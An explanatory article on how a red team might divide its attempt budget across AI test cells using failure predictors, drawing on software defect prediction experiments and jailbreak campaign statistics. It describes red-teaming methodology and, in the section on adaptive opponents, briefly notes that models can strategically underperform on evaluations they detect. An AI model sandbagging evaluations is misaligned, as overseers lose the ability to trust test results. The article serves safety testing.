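# Allocating a Red-Teaming Budget by Predicted Failure: What Carries Over from Software Defect Prediction

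## What is risk-guided testing, and what is a red-teaming budget?

Red-teaming an AI model means deliberately trying to make it fail, in order to find the failures before someone else does. NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes it in the glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and together with the developers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports no consensus on the scope or structure of red-teaming, or on the criteria for assessing it. Every red team has a budget, which is the fixed total of money, computing time or expert attention it can spend on its attempts.

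The budget is nearly always too small. Suppose a team wants to check 100 forbidden behaviours, such as writing malware or giving out a private address. It has 30 attack methods to try on each, under four deployment conditions (for example, the bare model and the model behind each of three filters). Each combination of behaviour, method and condition is a test cell, which gives 100 × 30 × 4 = 12,000 cells. With 20,000 attempts, the team can test every cell once and two thirds of them a second time.

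Real campaigns are larger but face the same limit. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tried four families of automated jailbreak (prompts built to get past a model's training to refuse) on three Anthropic models, across 7,826 harmful requests. There were about 94,000 combinations, so the study's hundreds of thousands of attempts averaged only a handful per combination. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released that July, reports over 700,000 GPU hours of automated jailbreak search, roughly eighty years on a single chip. Four outside organisations also tested for more than a month. The UK AI Security Institute still found jailbreaks that worked across many cybersecurity requests in every round of its testing, often within hours, and it expected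 to find more.

In risk-guided testing, the team scores each cell by how likely it is to fail, or by how bad a failure would be. It then allocates more of the budget's attempts to cells with higher scores, rather than giving every cell the same number or picking cells at random.

### What counts as a failure

A team can only steer testing towards failures it has a way to recognise. In red-teaming, a judge assesses whether each response is a failure. The judge can be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. Different judges can reach different verdicts on the same response. Suppose a model asked for fake news writes an absurd headline about a pizza-powered car and adds that the story is false. A phrase list counts this as a success for the attacker because the response contains no refusal, but a human reader may well see a harmless joke.

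That example comes from Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, who reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five of the papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. The team then ran eight automated judges over identical outputs. On 1,040 responses to one attack, all eight judges returned the same verdict in 928 cases, and in 918 of those the verdict was that the attack had failed. The trouble sat in the other 112 responses, which held 39 of the 48 that a human annotator had labelled as successes. (There was only one annotator, so these labels are a reference point rather than the truth.)

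Judging errors probably do more damage in a guided campaign than in a fixed benchmark, because early verdicts determine where later tests go. One classifier in the comparison missed 14 successful attacks among misinformation requests to a single model. A team that allocated its budget using that classifier would test misinformation less, even though the model was failing there. Another classifier flagged refusals that mentioned bombs, so a team using it would direct more tests to requests the model was already refusing.

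### Why one clean test proves little

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal one time and an answer the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (the setting that controls how random the choice of words is). A judge classed each response as refusal, partial help or full compliance. Between 18 and 28 percent of the requests, depending on the model, drew more than one of these verdicts. Some verdicts changed even at temperature zero, where the model should give the same answer every time. Larsen attributes this to small differences in the chips' arithmetic and to inconsistency in the judge.

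Those models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the requests included no attacks, so the percentages may not hold for the largest current models. The arithmetic of repeated testing applies to any model, though. A cell's failure rate, θ, is the chance that a single test there produces a failure. If the tests are independent, the chance that k tests produce no failures is (1 − θ)ᵏ. At θ = 0.05, a single test produces no failure 95 percent of the time, so testing each cell once would make about 95 of every 100 such cells look safe. Even twenty tests produce no failures 36 percent of the time, and it takes 59 tests to bring that chance below 5 percent.

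For a cell that fails once in a hundred tries, the required number of tests is 299, a figure Kaur (2026) also calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Running 299 tests in each of the 12,000 cells would take about 3.6 million attempts, but the team has 20,000.

Even a 1 percent failure rate matters, because attackers can retry. One published attack method samples 392 responses for every request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that, at a 1 percent chance per response, at least one of the 392 succeeds with probability 0.98.

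So a team can't establish each cell's failure rate separately. It needs a predictor, which uses results from one cell to estimate the failure rates of similar cells.

### The idea from software testing

An automated test generator is a program that writes tests for other programs. The common search-based kind starts from random tests, alters and recombines them, and keeps the ones that reach more of the code. It works through a project one class at a time (a class is a self-contained unit of code). *Defect Prediction Guided Search-Based Software Testing* (Perera, Aleti and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Apache Commons Math, an open-source library of around 800 classes, which takes 13 to 14 hours to test at one minute per class. Most classes contain no bug, so giving every class equal time spends most of those hours on clean code.

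A defect predictor is a rule or trained model that scores pieces of code by how likely they are to contain a bug, using signs such as how recently programmers changed or repaired the code. The proposal is to use these scores to give the test generator more time on suspect classes. For AI models, the counterpart would be a failure predictor, which scores test cells or individual prompts by how likely they are to produce a failure.

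The analogy is good but not exact. A class either contains a bug or doesn't, whereas a cell has a failure rate. During its run, a search-based generator can measure which code a test reached but not whether the test exposed a bug, so the predictions have to be made beforehand. A red team gets a verdict after every attempt and can use it to redirect the remaining ones, which is an advantage over the software method, at least when the judge is reliable.

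A program comes with a list of classes to test, but a red team has no complete list of what a model might do wrong, so it has to draw up its own grid of possible failures. The team will make no attempts to find a failure outside that grid, however good the predictor is.

### Recall, precision and attack success rate

Suppose 100 of 1,000 test cells are faulty. Every cell has a failure rate, so "faulty" needs a cut-off, such as a rate above 5 percent. A failure predictor flags 200 cells, and 80 of them are faulty.

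Recall is the share of the truly faulty cells that the predictor flagged, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of the flagged cells that are truly faulty, here 80 of 200, or 40 percent. *How good does a Defect Predictor need to be* (Perera, Aleti and colleagues, 2021) defines both in the same way for buggy code and describes the effect of each kind of error. A false alarm makes the test generator waste effort on clean code, and a missed bug can leave the faulty code untested. Lift compares the number of faulty cells in the flagged group with the number expected in a random group of the same size. A random group of 200 cells would contain about 20 faulty ones, so a flagged group with 80 has a lift of 4.

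Suppose the team runs five attempts in each of the 200 flagged cells and records 60 failures spread over 40 cells. The attack success rate is 6 percent if it means the share of the 1,000 attempts that succeeded, and 20 percent if it means the share of flagged cells in which at least one attempt succeeded. Published studies use the term for both, and the two can differ widely. One study asked an older Llama model 160 supposedly harmful questions once each, with no attack, and reported success on 31 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues later asked it the same questions 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers very random, and at least one answer succeeded for 83 percent of them. The judges differed slightly between the two studies, but most of the increase must come from counting the best of 50 tries at that setting.

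OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "attacker budget" in this second sense. For a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in all n. This budget is an assumption about how persistent an attacker will be. A red team has to divide a different budget, its own total, among all cells.

In the example, the 6 and 20 percent figures describe only the 200 cells that the predictor picked, not the model as a whole. The team made no attempts on the 20 faulty cells that the predictor missed, so those faults don't appear in the results. The obvious protection is to set aside some unguided tests, which the team chooses by a rule that doesn't use the predictor, usually at random.

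### Finding many failures, finding the worst, and estimating how often

The best way to divide the budget depends on what the team wants from it, and teams want at least three things.

The most common goal is to find as many distinct failures as possible. One reproducible example is enough to show developers that something needs repair, even if nobody knows how often the failure occurs. Fifty successful attacks that use the same trick to elicit the same behaviour count as one finding, so a rule that selects attacks only by success rate will produce many duplicates.

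A team may care more about the worst failures than about how many it finds. The GPT-5.6 campaign used its GPU time to find universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each, so one can matter more than a thousand isolated failures.

Or the team may want to estimate how often the model fails in use. This needs tests that resemble ordinary use, rather than tests chosen to find failures. The GPT-5.6 card contains results from both kinds of test. On a benchmark that OpenAI built from deliberately difficult prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the models, gave disallowed answers to about 5 percent of the prompts on sexual content. To forecast ordinary use, OpenAI took a sample of past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model generate a new final reply for each, and labelled the results. The forecast for disallowed sexual content was 0.07 percent.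 The two figures can both be right because they measure different things, but using the benchmark figure as an estimate for ordinary use would give a rate about seventy times the forecast.

A small example shows how the goals can favor different allocations. A team has 100 attempts to divide between two cells. In one, the model insults a user who provokes it, with θ = 0.5. In the other, it gives usable help with a weapon, with θ = 0.01. Using all 100 attempts on the insults would produce a high success rate, with about 50 failures, but only one finding. Ten attempts would almost certainly produce the same finding, and using the other 90 on the weapon cell would give a 60 percent chance of exposing that failure. To estimate how often users meet a failure, the team would also need to know how common each situation is in real conversations, whichever split it chose.

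### The allocation problem

The team has a budget of B attempts and must choose a number nᵢ for each cell i, so that the nᵢ add up to B. If it knew every failure rate θᵢ, it could work out the best division for its chosen goal. Instead, it has to guess the rates from earlier evaluations and from the current evaluation's results so far. The success rates recorded in earlier evaluations form a historical prior, which suggests what to try first.

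*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) formalises a narrower version of this problem. For one harmful request, a scheduler orders a fixed library of 30 attacks, and an evaluator tries them in that order until one succeeds or the limit of K attempts is reached. The aim is to maximise the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. This formulation is clear and useful, but it leaves out the choice of which behaviours to test and counts all successes equally.

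The central question is whether a predictor trained on past failures can divide a red-teaming budget so that the same number of attempts finds more failures, or worse ones, than an even or random division would. Software defect prediction gives some reason to think it can. But that method depends on future bugs resembling past ones, and with AI models this could stop being true in three ways.

The target may have changed since the last red-teaming campaign, because developers retrain models and add safeguards, often in response to what the last red team found. The best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search succeeded 10 percent of the time in the company's first internal campaign and not at all after further mitigations. Testers would waste attempts if they relied on a historical prior that still ranked this jailbreak near the top.

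The failure may be of a new kind, and there is no obvious reason for a predictor trained on known failures to score it highly. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) observes that AI models routinely succeed and fail in ways people do not foresee, and calls for methods aimed at rare and emergent problems.

Red-teaming may also involve an opponent who adapts. A bug does not move in response to testing, but an attacker can change strategy mid-conversation after reading the model's replies, or learn which cells the testers favour and work on the others. Kaur points out that models themselves can strategically underperform on evaluations they detect. If a model does this, the cells that look safest may be the ones where it noticed the test.

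## How does a defect predictor steer test generation, and what does it gain?

The most direct trial of the software method is a 2020 experiment by Perera and colleagues, which used three programs in sequence. Schwa, an existing defect predictor, scores every class in a project. The team's own program, BADS (Budget Allocation Based on Defect Scores), converts the scores into a number of seconds for each class. EvoSuite, a widely used test generator for Java, then generates tests for each class for that long. The team compared this with giving EvoSuite the same total time, split equally among the classes.

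### How Schwa scores a class

Schwa reads the project's version history, a log of saved changes called commits, and doesn't examine the code itself. For each class, it records every change, every bug fix, and every change by a new author. Earlier research had linked all three to later bugs. New code brings new mistakes, and a recently repaired file often contains more bugs.

Recent events count for more than old ones. Schwa places each commit on a scale from t = 0, the oldest commit it considers, to t = 1, the latest. At the setting the team used, the weight of an event is

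1 / (1 + exp(−12t + 8))

This gives 0.98 for an event in the latest commit, 0.12 for one in the middle of the scale, and almost zero for one at the far end. The team ran Schwa on the last 500 commits because that gave the most accurate predictions in preliminary trials.

Schwa adds up the weights for each kind of event and combines the three totals into a sum s. Repairs count for half of the mix, and changes and new authors for a quarter each. The defect score is then

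p = 1 − exp(−s)

Suppose a class has had two changes, both by people who already knew it: an ordinary edit in the middle of the scale and a bug repair in the latest commit. The repair counts as both a change and a repair, so s = 0.25 × (0.12 + 0.98) + 0.5 × 0.98, or about 0.77, and the defect score is about 0.54. A class that nobody has changed in 500 commits scores zero.

Perera and colleagues call this score a probability, but the formula is not based on how often such classes turn out to be buggy. Schwa therefore needs no training on labelled examples, which is one reason the team chose it. The lack of a true probability matters little here, because BADS uses only the order of the scores.

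### How BADS divides the time

A perfect predictor would let the allocator give all the time to the buggy classes, but Schwa gives almost every class a score above zero, and only a few are buggy. BADS therefore ranks the classes and gives the top half 90 percent of the total time and the bottom half 10 percent. If the budget averages 15 seconds per class, classes in the top half get an average of 27 seconds and those in the bottom half get 3.

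Classes in the bottom half all get the same. In the top half, each class first gets 15 seconds, which is what it would have had in an even split. BADS divides the rest in proportion to a weight

w = 0.024 + 0.973 × exp(−10.47r)

where r is the class's place in the ranking, from 0 for the most suspect to 1 for the least. The weight is about 1 for the first class, 0.14 a fifth of the way down and 0.03 at the midpoint, so a small number of classes take most of the surplus.

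Classes in the top half are unlikely to do worse under this scheme, because all of their extra time comes from the bottom half. *Using Defect Prediction to Improve the Bug Detection Capability* (Perera, 2020), which outlines the doctoral project behind the experiment, explains that the guaranteed minimum allows for the predictor's mistakes. Each class in the bottom half got only 2 seconds, because the budget also had to cover the running time of Schwa and BADS, about 0.7 seconds per class.

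### Why extra seconds find more bugs

EvoSuite searches for tests that reach every branch of a class, meaning every outcome of every decision in the code. It often succeeds quickly, sometimes within 20 seconds. But a test can reach a faulty line without exposing the fault.

One bug in the experiment was in a function that calculates the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The function checks whether either number is zero by multiplying them and testing whether the product is zero. For some large pairs, such as 1,073,741,824 and 1,032, the product is too big for Java's integer format and wraps round to zero, so the function behaves as if one of the numbers were zero. A test that uses an actual zero runs the same line without exposing the bug. The search also favours inputs whose product is close to zero, which leads it away from the large numbers that would expose it.

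With an even split, EvoSuite generated about 31 tests per run that reached this branch, and it missed the bug in all 20 runs. Schwa had placed the class in the top tenth of its project, so the guided version had 37 seconds. It generated about 50 such tests per run and found the bug in 7 of 20 runs. The extra time helped in the same way that extra attempts help in a test cell with a low failure rate.

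### What the 2020 experiment found

Perera and colleagues used 434 bugs from six projects in Defects4J, a public collection of real bugs in open-source Java projects. For each bug, Defects4J holds one version of the project with the bug and another with the developers' repair. Schwa scored the classes as they stood at the commit just before the repair, so its scores could not use information from the repair. The team tried two budgets, averaging 15 and 30 seconds per class, and ran everything 20 times because the search is partly random. The experiment took about 34,600 hours of computing.

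At 15 seconds per class, the guided version found an average of 151.45 bugs per run, compared with 133.95 for the even split. The gain of 17.5 bugs, or 13.1 percent, was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). A randomly chosen guided run finds more bugs than a randomly chosen even-split run about 94 percent of the time.

At 30 seconds, the averages were 171.45 bugs with the predictor and 166.9 with an even split. The gain had shrunk to under 3 percent and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.067). With twice the time, an even split already searches the suspect classes reasonably well, so the predictor has less to add. Doubling the time raised the even split's total by 33 bugs, about twice as many as the predictor added at the shorter budget.

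Over all 20 runs at the tighter budget, the guided version found 35 bugs that the even split never found, but it never found 14 that the even split did. Sorting the finds by where Schwa had ranked the class shows why. A "find" is a buggy class in which the tests exposed the bug, and the counts are averaged over the 20 runs. The even split gave every class 15 seconds.

| Place in Schwa's ranking | Buggy classes | Average seconds, guided | Finds, guided | Finds, even split |
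|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 266 | 66.6 | 96.25 | 69.45 |
| Second tenth | 72 | 20.8 | 28.40 | 26.40 |
| Rest of the top half | 114 | about 16 | 35.00 | 33.75 |
| Bottom half | 59 | 2.0 | 9.05 | 18.55 |
| All | 511 | | 168.70 | 148.15 |

Schwa predicted defects well. The top tenth of its ranking contained 52 percent of the buggy classes, a lift of about 5, and the top half contained 88 percent. The guided version gained about 27 finds in the top tenth and 3 more in the rest of the top half, but lost between 9 and 10 in the bottom half.

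Returns diminished steeply at both ends of the ranking. In the top tenth, more than four times as much time produced only 39 percent more finds. In the bottom half, the guided version had 87 percent less time and still made about half of the finds. Guidance therefore helped only modestly, even with a good predictor, because the first seconds in any class are the most productive, and BADS gave up some of them for later, less productive seconds in other classes.

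The bugs that Schwa ranked low were no harder to find. With equal time for every class, EvoSuite exposed the bug in 26 percent of the buggy classes in the top tenth and 31 percent of those in the bottom half. When Schwa's scores guided the allocation of time, the figure for the bottom half fell to 15 percent. Schwa's score estimates how likely a class is to contain a bug, not how easily a test will expose it. A red team's predictor could have the same limitation. If it wrongly ranked a cell with a high θ near the bottom, a campaign that copied BADS would give that cell very few attempts, even though its failures are easy to find.

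### How fair was the comparison?

EvoSuite normally keeps one test for each branch, trims the set, and stops once it has reached every branch. Perera and colleagues had it generate several tests per branch, keep them all, and continue until time ran out. They used these settings for both the predictor-guided split and the even split, so the 13.1 percent gain comes from allocation alone.

The settings mattered more than the allocation. With an even split at 15 seconds per class, the usual trimmed version found 85.75 bugs and the changed version found 133.95, an increase of 56 percent. At 30 seconds the increase was 79 percent. Doubling the time raised the trimmed version's total only to 93.45. Guided allocation would probably have gained less with the trimmed version, since a generator that stops when it has covered the code can't make much use of extra time. Similarly, sending more red-teaming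 attempts to a suspect cell should help only if the attack method produces attempts that differ from the earlier ones.

The team calculated time allowances for whole projects but ran the generator only on the 511 classes known to be buggy. This saved a lot of computing and doesn't distort the count of bugs found, because a class without a recorded bug could not have added to it. It does leave out some of the work a real project would involve, since EvoSuite would also write tests for hundreds of clean classes and someone would have to deal with the results.

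Checking the tests could take a developer a lot of work, because the experiment relied on a repaired version of the program to decide whether a test had found a bug. EvoSuite generates tests from the existing code, so they record its current behaviour, right or wrong. The team ran each set of tests on the buggy version, where it had to pass, and then on the repaired version. If a test now failed, it had captured the faulty behaviour, and the team counted the bug as found. A developer with a new bug has no repaired version, so they would have to read the tests and notice that one of them lists a wrong answer as the expected result. The changed settings also produce very large sets of tests. Red-teaming has a version of this problem, but a harmful answer is usually easier to recognise than a wrong number in a long list of generated tests.

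Another limit is that people had already found and fixed every bug in Defects4J. Developers tend to notice bugs in code that they use and change often, and Schwa gives high scores to that same code. Unreported bugs in neglected classes aren't in the collection. The ranking may therefore look better on Defects4J than it would on the bugs still hidden in the same projects. Making predictions first and collecting the bugs afterwards would fix this, but researchers rarely do it. *Automatic Test Case Generation Guided by Ensemble Bug Prediction* (Marçal, 2024) cites a review in which only one of 254 studies did so.

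Perera and colleagues used pilot runs to choose the 90/10 split and the shape of the curve, but they don't say whether the pilot bugs were separate from the 434 in the main test. If the two sets overlapped, the settings may fit the test bugs a little too well.

### Putting existing tests in a better order

Schwa had already proved useful for a simpler job, choosing the order in which to run existing tests. Large projects often have thousands of tests that developers wrote by hand, and running them all after every change takes time. In *An Empirical Study on the Use of Defect Prediction*, Paterson, Campos and colleagues (2019) built a tool called G-clef that first runs the tests covering the class with the highest defect score, then those covering the next class, and so on. The budget here is the number of tests a developer runs before one of them fails.

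The team tuned Schwa on 30 bugs from Defects4J and ran the comparison on 365 others. On average, G-clef ran 27.6 percent of a project's tests before reaching one that exposed the bug, compared with 39.4 percent for a random order. The best competing method, which always picks the test that covers the most code not yet covered, ran 32.1 percent, but its difference from G-clef was not statistically significant. The paper's main figures are reductions of 9.48 percent against orderings based on code coverage and 10.5 percent against orderings based on past test results. These are probably percentages of the whole test suite, because the relative reductions in the number of tests run are larger.

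Better predictions would have helped far more than a better ordering rule. When Paterson and colleagues replaced Schwa's ranking with a perfect one that always put the buggy class first, the best version of G-clef needed only 8.6 percent of the tests. In Schwa's ranking, the buggy class was on average only 13 percent of the way down the list, but in the worst case it was 94 percent of the way down.

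In the tuning, none of the 726 combinations of settings was significantly better than any other at ranking the buggy classes. The best combination put most of the weight on ordinary changes and very little on repairs, while Schwa's default, which Perera and colleagues used a year later, puts half of the weight on repairs.

In a comparison on 82 bugs, G-clef did much worse in one project than methods that look at which tests have failed before. In JFreeChart, a charting library, it needed 46 percent of the tests to find the bugs, while the history-based methods needed between 8 and 13 percent. The comparison included only six JFreeChart bugs, but the explanation is convincing: the tests that exposed them had also failed in two thirds of the earlier versions that contained those tests. In two other projects, the relevant tests had never failed before, and G-clef did better than all the history-based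 methods. A red team that relies on past failures should likewise expect them to be a strong guide when the same tests fail again, but no help in finding failures on tests that have always passed.

### Later versions of the method

One way researchers have since tried to improve on the 2020 design is to steer the search within a class as well as between classes. A buggy class may have dozens of methods (the separate functions it contains), of which only one or two are faulty, but EvoSuite treats them all as equally important. In a pilot on 60 bugs, Perera told the search which methods were faulty, as a perfect predictor would, and it found 11 percent more bugs at 15 seconds and about 21 percent more at both 30 and 60 seconds. This gain did not shrink as the budget grew, unlike the gain from dividing time between classes, though no real predictor is perfect. Perera, Aleti and colleagues (2022)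 extended the idea to 420 bugs in *An Experimental Assessment of Using Theoretical Defect Predictors*, using simulated predictors.

Another is to replace Schwa with an ensemble, a predictor that combines the outputs of several trained models. Marçal used five ensembles and six single models to allocate EvoSuite's time on 155 buggy versions of four Java projects. On average, the ensembles did better than the single models in all four projects. In Joda-Time, a library for dates and times, they found 35 percent of the bugs, compared with 31 percent for the single models and 21 percent for EvoSuite without a predictor. In Commons Compress the figures were 6.5, 3.8 and 3.4 percent. *EP-BAST* (2024), a conference paper on the same allocation method, also reports that ensembles beat single models.

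This is weaker evidence than the 2020 experiment. Marçal ran each setup only five times, because of limited hardware. The predictor set the time for each class with no limit on the total, so the methods could use different total amounts of time. In most cases the ensembles took no longer than plain EvoSuite, which suggests that extra time does not fully explain their results, but on Joda-Time one of them took nearly twice as long. Plain EvoSuite found 3 percent of the bugs in Commons Lang in Marçal's study, while the even split in the 2020 experiment found more than a third. The two studies used different rules for what counts as finding a bug, and probably different generator settings, so only the comparisons within each study mean much.

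The newest branch of this work applies defect prediction to fuzzing, in which one program feeds another random or partly random inputs and checks for crashes. *Defect prediction guided greybox fuzz testing* (Jin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents DPFuzz, an add-on that directs a fuzzer towards the modules most likely to be defective. In its best result on 12 open-source programs, DPFuzz triggered 18.6 percent more unique crashes, a figure that duplicates don't inflate. Fuzzing is closer to red-teaming than EvoSuite's method is, because a crash reveals a failure during the run.

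## How accurate must the predictor be, and does it carry over to new code?

Schwa, the predictor in the 2020 experiment, was unusually good, and a red team can't count on having one as good. Perera, Aleti and colleagues (2021) studied the effect of worse predictors in *How good does a Defect Predictor need to be* by simulating twelve predictors with preset error rates. Recall ranged from 75 to 100 percent in steps of 5, and precision was either 75 or 100 percent.

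The simulation uses bugs from Defects4J, which records the methods developers changed or removed to repair each bug, so the team knew which methods were buggy. In a project with 100 buggy methods, a simulated predictor with 75 percent recall and 75 percent precision flags 75 of them and 25 clean methods, all chosen at random. The team gave these flags to a version of EvoSuite that works only on flagged methods and skips any class that has none. Each remaining class got two minutes. The experiment covered 420 bugs, with 25 runs per bug for each predictor.

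### A missed bug costs more than a false alarm

With each 5-point drop in recall, 7.5 fewer bugs were found on average. Recall accounted for about 89 percent of the variation in the number of bugs found, and precision for less than half of one percent. Predictors with 75 percent precision even did slightly better than those with 100 percent. The team checked whether the false alarms had helped to find bugs and found that they hadn't.

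The asymmetry comes from how the generator uses the flags. A false alarm takes some time away from other code, but a class with no flagged method gets no tests. Each 5-point loss of recall left 15 more bugs in skipped classes. Since the total number of bugs found fell by 7.5, the generator would probably have found about half of those 15 if it had tested those classes.

The generator was less likely to skip bugs that spread over several methods, because it still tests part of the buggy code if the predictor flags only one of those methods. When recall fell from 100 to 75 percent, the generator skipped 24.7 percent of the bugs confined to one method but only 4.5 percent of the others. A red team would get similar protection when one weakness shows up in several cells, but only if the predictor's errors in those cells are independent. The simulated errors were random, but real ones tend to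 cluster. Schwa's misses, for instance, are concentrated in code that nobody has changed for a long time.

The design also made false alarms seem less wasteful than they are. As in the 2020 experiment, the team ran the generator only on classes known to contain a bug, so false alarms in other classes wasted no effort. The team also tested no predictor with precision below 75 percent. At that level, only one flagged method in four is clean, which limits the waste even in a full run. Perera and colleagues say they can draw no conclusion about predictors with lower precision, of which there are many. A review they cite found published predictors with precision as low as 5 percent and recall as low as 25 percent.

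They advise lowering the predictor's cut-off so that it flags more code, as long as precision stays above 75 percent, and giving code predicted clean at least a minimum probability of being tested. BADS had already done something like the second by giving every class a few seconds, which exposed some of the bugs that Schwa had ranked low. The harm done when the predictor misses a bug therefore depends on the allocator too, and a team that distrusts its predictor can reduce that harm without improving the predictions.

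### Rare failures and low precision

Most red teams can't reach 75 percent precision because failures are too rare. In the earlier grid of 12,000 test cells, a failure rate of 0.5 percent would mean 60 faulty cells. A failure predictor with 85 percent recall would flag 51 of them. If its false-alarm rate, the share of clean cells it wrongly flags, were 10 percent, it would also flag 1,194 clean cells. Its precision would then be 51 out of 1,245, or about 4 percent.

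That looks hopeless, but the flagged cells make up about a tenth of the grid and contain 85 percent of the faulty ones, a lift of about 8. If π is the share of cells that are faulty, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

lift = precision / π = r / (rπ + f(1 − π))

When π is small, the lift is close to r/f, which doesn't depend on how rare failures are. Precision is close to π times r/f, so it falls as failures become rarer. On a grid where 10 percent of the cells were faulty, the same predictor would have a precision of 49 percent and a lift of only 4.9.

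For allocation, lift is the more useful number. An even split of 20,000 attempts gives each cell fewer than two, while the flagged cells alone would get 16 each. If every faulty cell has a failure rate of 0.05, the even split exposes about 5 of the 60 and the concentrated one about 29. (The concentrated split would never expose the 9 faulty cells that the predictor missed.)

Low precision is a more serious problem when a person has to check every flag than in an automated attack, where a false alarm only wastes attempts. In this example, the person would check about 23 false alarms for each real fault, and developers soon stop trusting a tool like that.

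All of this assumes that the predictor keeps its 85 percent recall and 10 percent false-alarm rate on cells it has never seen. Software researchers have tested the equivalent assumption about code for nearly two decades, and it often fails.

### Other projects

A defect predictor normally learns from the history of the project it will be used on. A new project has no history, but its developers can borrow a predictor from an older project. Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues (2009), in *Cross-project defect prediction*, tested this approach on 12 systems, including the Firefox and Internet Explorer browsers, several parts of Windows, and the Eclipse programming tool. They trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another, for 622 combinations. They counted a combination as a success if precision, recall and accuracy (the share of predictions that were correct) all exceeded 75 percent.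 Only 21 combinations (3.4 percent) succeeded.

The results were erratic, as the two browsers show. A model trained on Firefox predicted defects in Internet Explorer with 76 percent precision and 88 percent recall. In the other direction, precision was 54 percent and recall was 4 percent, so the model missed nearly every defective part of Firefox. Choosing a project from the same domain does not reliably prevent such failures. Across all the combinations, a shared domain was associated with higher accuracy but had no significant effect on precision or recall.

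The 3.4 percent figure is probably too pessimistic for allocation, because the threshold for success was high. Zimmermann and colleagues list six predictors from an earlier study of prediction within a single project, and only two exceeded 75 percent on both precision and recall. Recall of 4 percent would be bad for almost any purpose, but a borrowed predictor with 40 percent precision and 80 percent recall would also count as a failure here, and it could still guide a test generator well if few of the files were buggy.

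*Cross-Project Bug Localization* (2026) cites a survey of 90 studies in which using a predictor trained on other projects helped under some conditions and hurt under others, with no single reliable sign of which to expect. Avelino (2026), in *Multi-stage Dynamic Selection for Cross-Project Defect Prediction*, trains many classifiers on outside projects and then picks the most competent ones for each module of the new project. On 82 projects, this did better than earlier cross-project methods in most comparisons, though that is an easier test than matching a predictor trained on the project's own history.

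*Understanding Software Defect Prediction* (2026) finds no general link between a model's uncertainty and poor performance on another project. Whether the two went together depended on the collection of datasets and on the measure of performance. A team that borrows a predictor therefore can't rely on low confidence as a warning and has to check the predictions against results from the new project, including some from code that the predictor ranked low.

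### Later code in the same project

Predictors also become less accurate over time on the projects they were trained on. In *Are Fix-Inducing Changes a Moving Target?*, McIntosh and Kamei (2018) studied models that score each code change as a developer submits it, using 37,524 changes to Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and OpenStack, a platform for running cloud services. They measured each model's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen bad change above a randomly chosen good one, and how closely its predicted probabilities matched outcomes. Both measures had worsened considerably a year after training.

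The size of a change or the experience of its author could be a strong sign of risk in one period and a weaker one in the next, so a model trained on the first period misjudged their effect in the second. McIntosh and Kamei recommend retraining on data from the last three months. For deciding what a project should improve in general, they recommend using six months of data or more, because a longer record is less affected by the peculiarities of any one period. Both systems were evolving rapidly, and a project that changes more slowly might allow longer gaps between retraining. An AI model can change more abruptly than either system, since one round of retraining can alter all of its behaviour at once.

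Retraining on recent software changes means relying on the least reliable labels, because nobody knows that a change was bad until someone finds the bug, which can take months. *KG-Commit* (Hesamolhokama, Beyrami Aghbash and colleagues, 2026) tested a predictor under realistic conditions of this kind, with changes arriving one at a time. The predictor maintains a map of the project (its files, authors, code structure and past changes) and updates it after every change, which takes about 1.3 seconds. Over 11 Apache projects its AUC was 0.809, where 0.5 is chance, the best of the seven methods compared. So a predictor that keeps learning can still rank changes fairly well, at least within the project it learns from.

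Hesamolhokama and colleagues also warn that scores can be misleadingly high. Some of them had found in earlier work that this happens to predictors of buggy files when the same files, often with the same labels, appear in both training and test data. A model can then do well by memorizing which files were buggy in the training data.

### New vulnerabilities

Security vulnerabilities are closer to what a red team looks for, because they are rare and nobody has yet found the ones that matter most. Most recent detectors are language models that read one function at a time and label it vulnerable or safe. Researchers usually grade them by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high.

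Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, argue that popular benchmarks made vulnerability detectors look far better than they were. In BigVul, one of the most widely used, only a quarter of the functions labelled vulnerable really were. About 13 percent of the vulnerable test functions also appeared word for word in the training data, and because the data was split at random, a model could train on later code and be tested on earlier code. The team built a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul, which uses the oldest 80 percent of the code for training and the newest 10 percent for testing. StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored an F1 of 68 percent when trained and tested on BigVul. The same trained model scored 3 percent on PrimeVul, and retraining on PrimeVul's older code raised this only to 18 percent.

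The drop has several causes: better labels, no duplicates, later code, and a lower rate of vulnerabilities than in BigVul. The lower rate reduces precision, and therefore F1, even if the predictor ranks code just as well.

In a test closer to practical use, Ding and colleagues set each detector to wrongly flag at most 0.5 percent of the safe functions. The retrained StarCoder2 then missed about 90 percent of the vulnerable ones. The researchers conclude that such models are far from useful for detecting vulnerabilities, which is fair if the detector has to catch them all. But the model would still help a tester with time for only 200 functions decide which to test. The test set had 695 vulnerable functions among 25,911. At this setting the model flagged about 200 functions, of which about 72 were vulnerable, a lift of about 14.

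In the other common kind of failure, a detector flags nearly everything. *From Lab to Reality* (Lu and Lagaisse, 2025) collected 200 vulnerabilities in Linux and the Chromium browser, all disclosed from May 2025 onwards, and used them to test two kinds of detector. Each was trained separately on four older datasets, and F1 ranged from 3.5 to 8.7 percent. LineVul, one of the two, had 100 percent recall after training on the Devign dataset, but only because it flagged almost every function. After training on BigVul, it flagged fewer and did somewhat better than chance.

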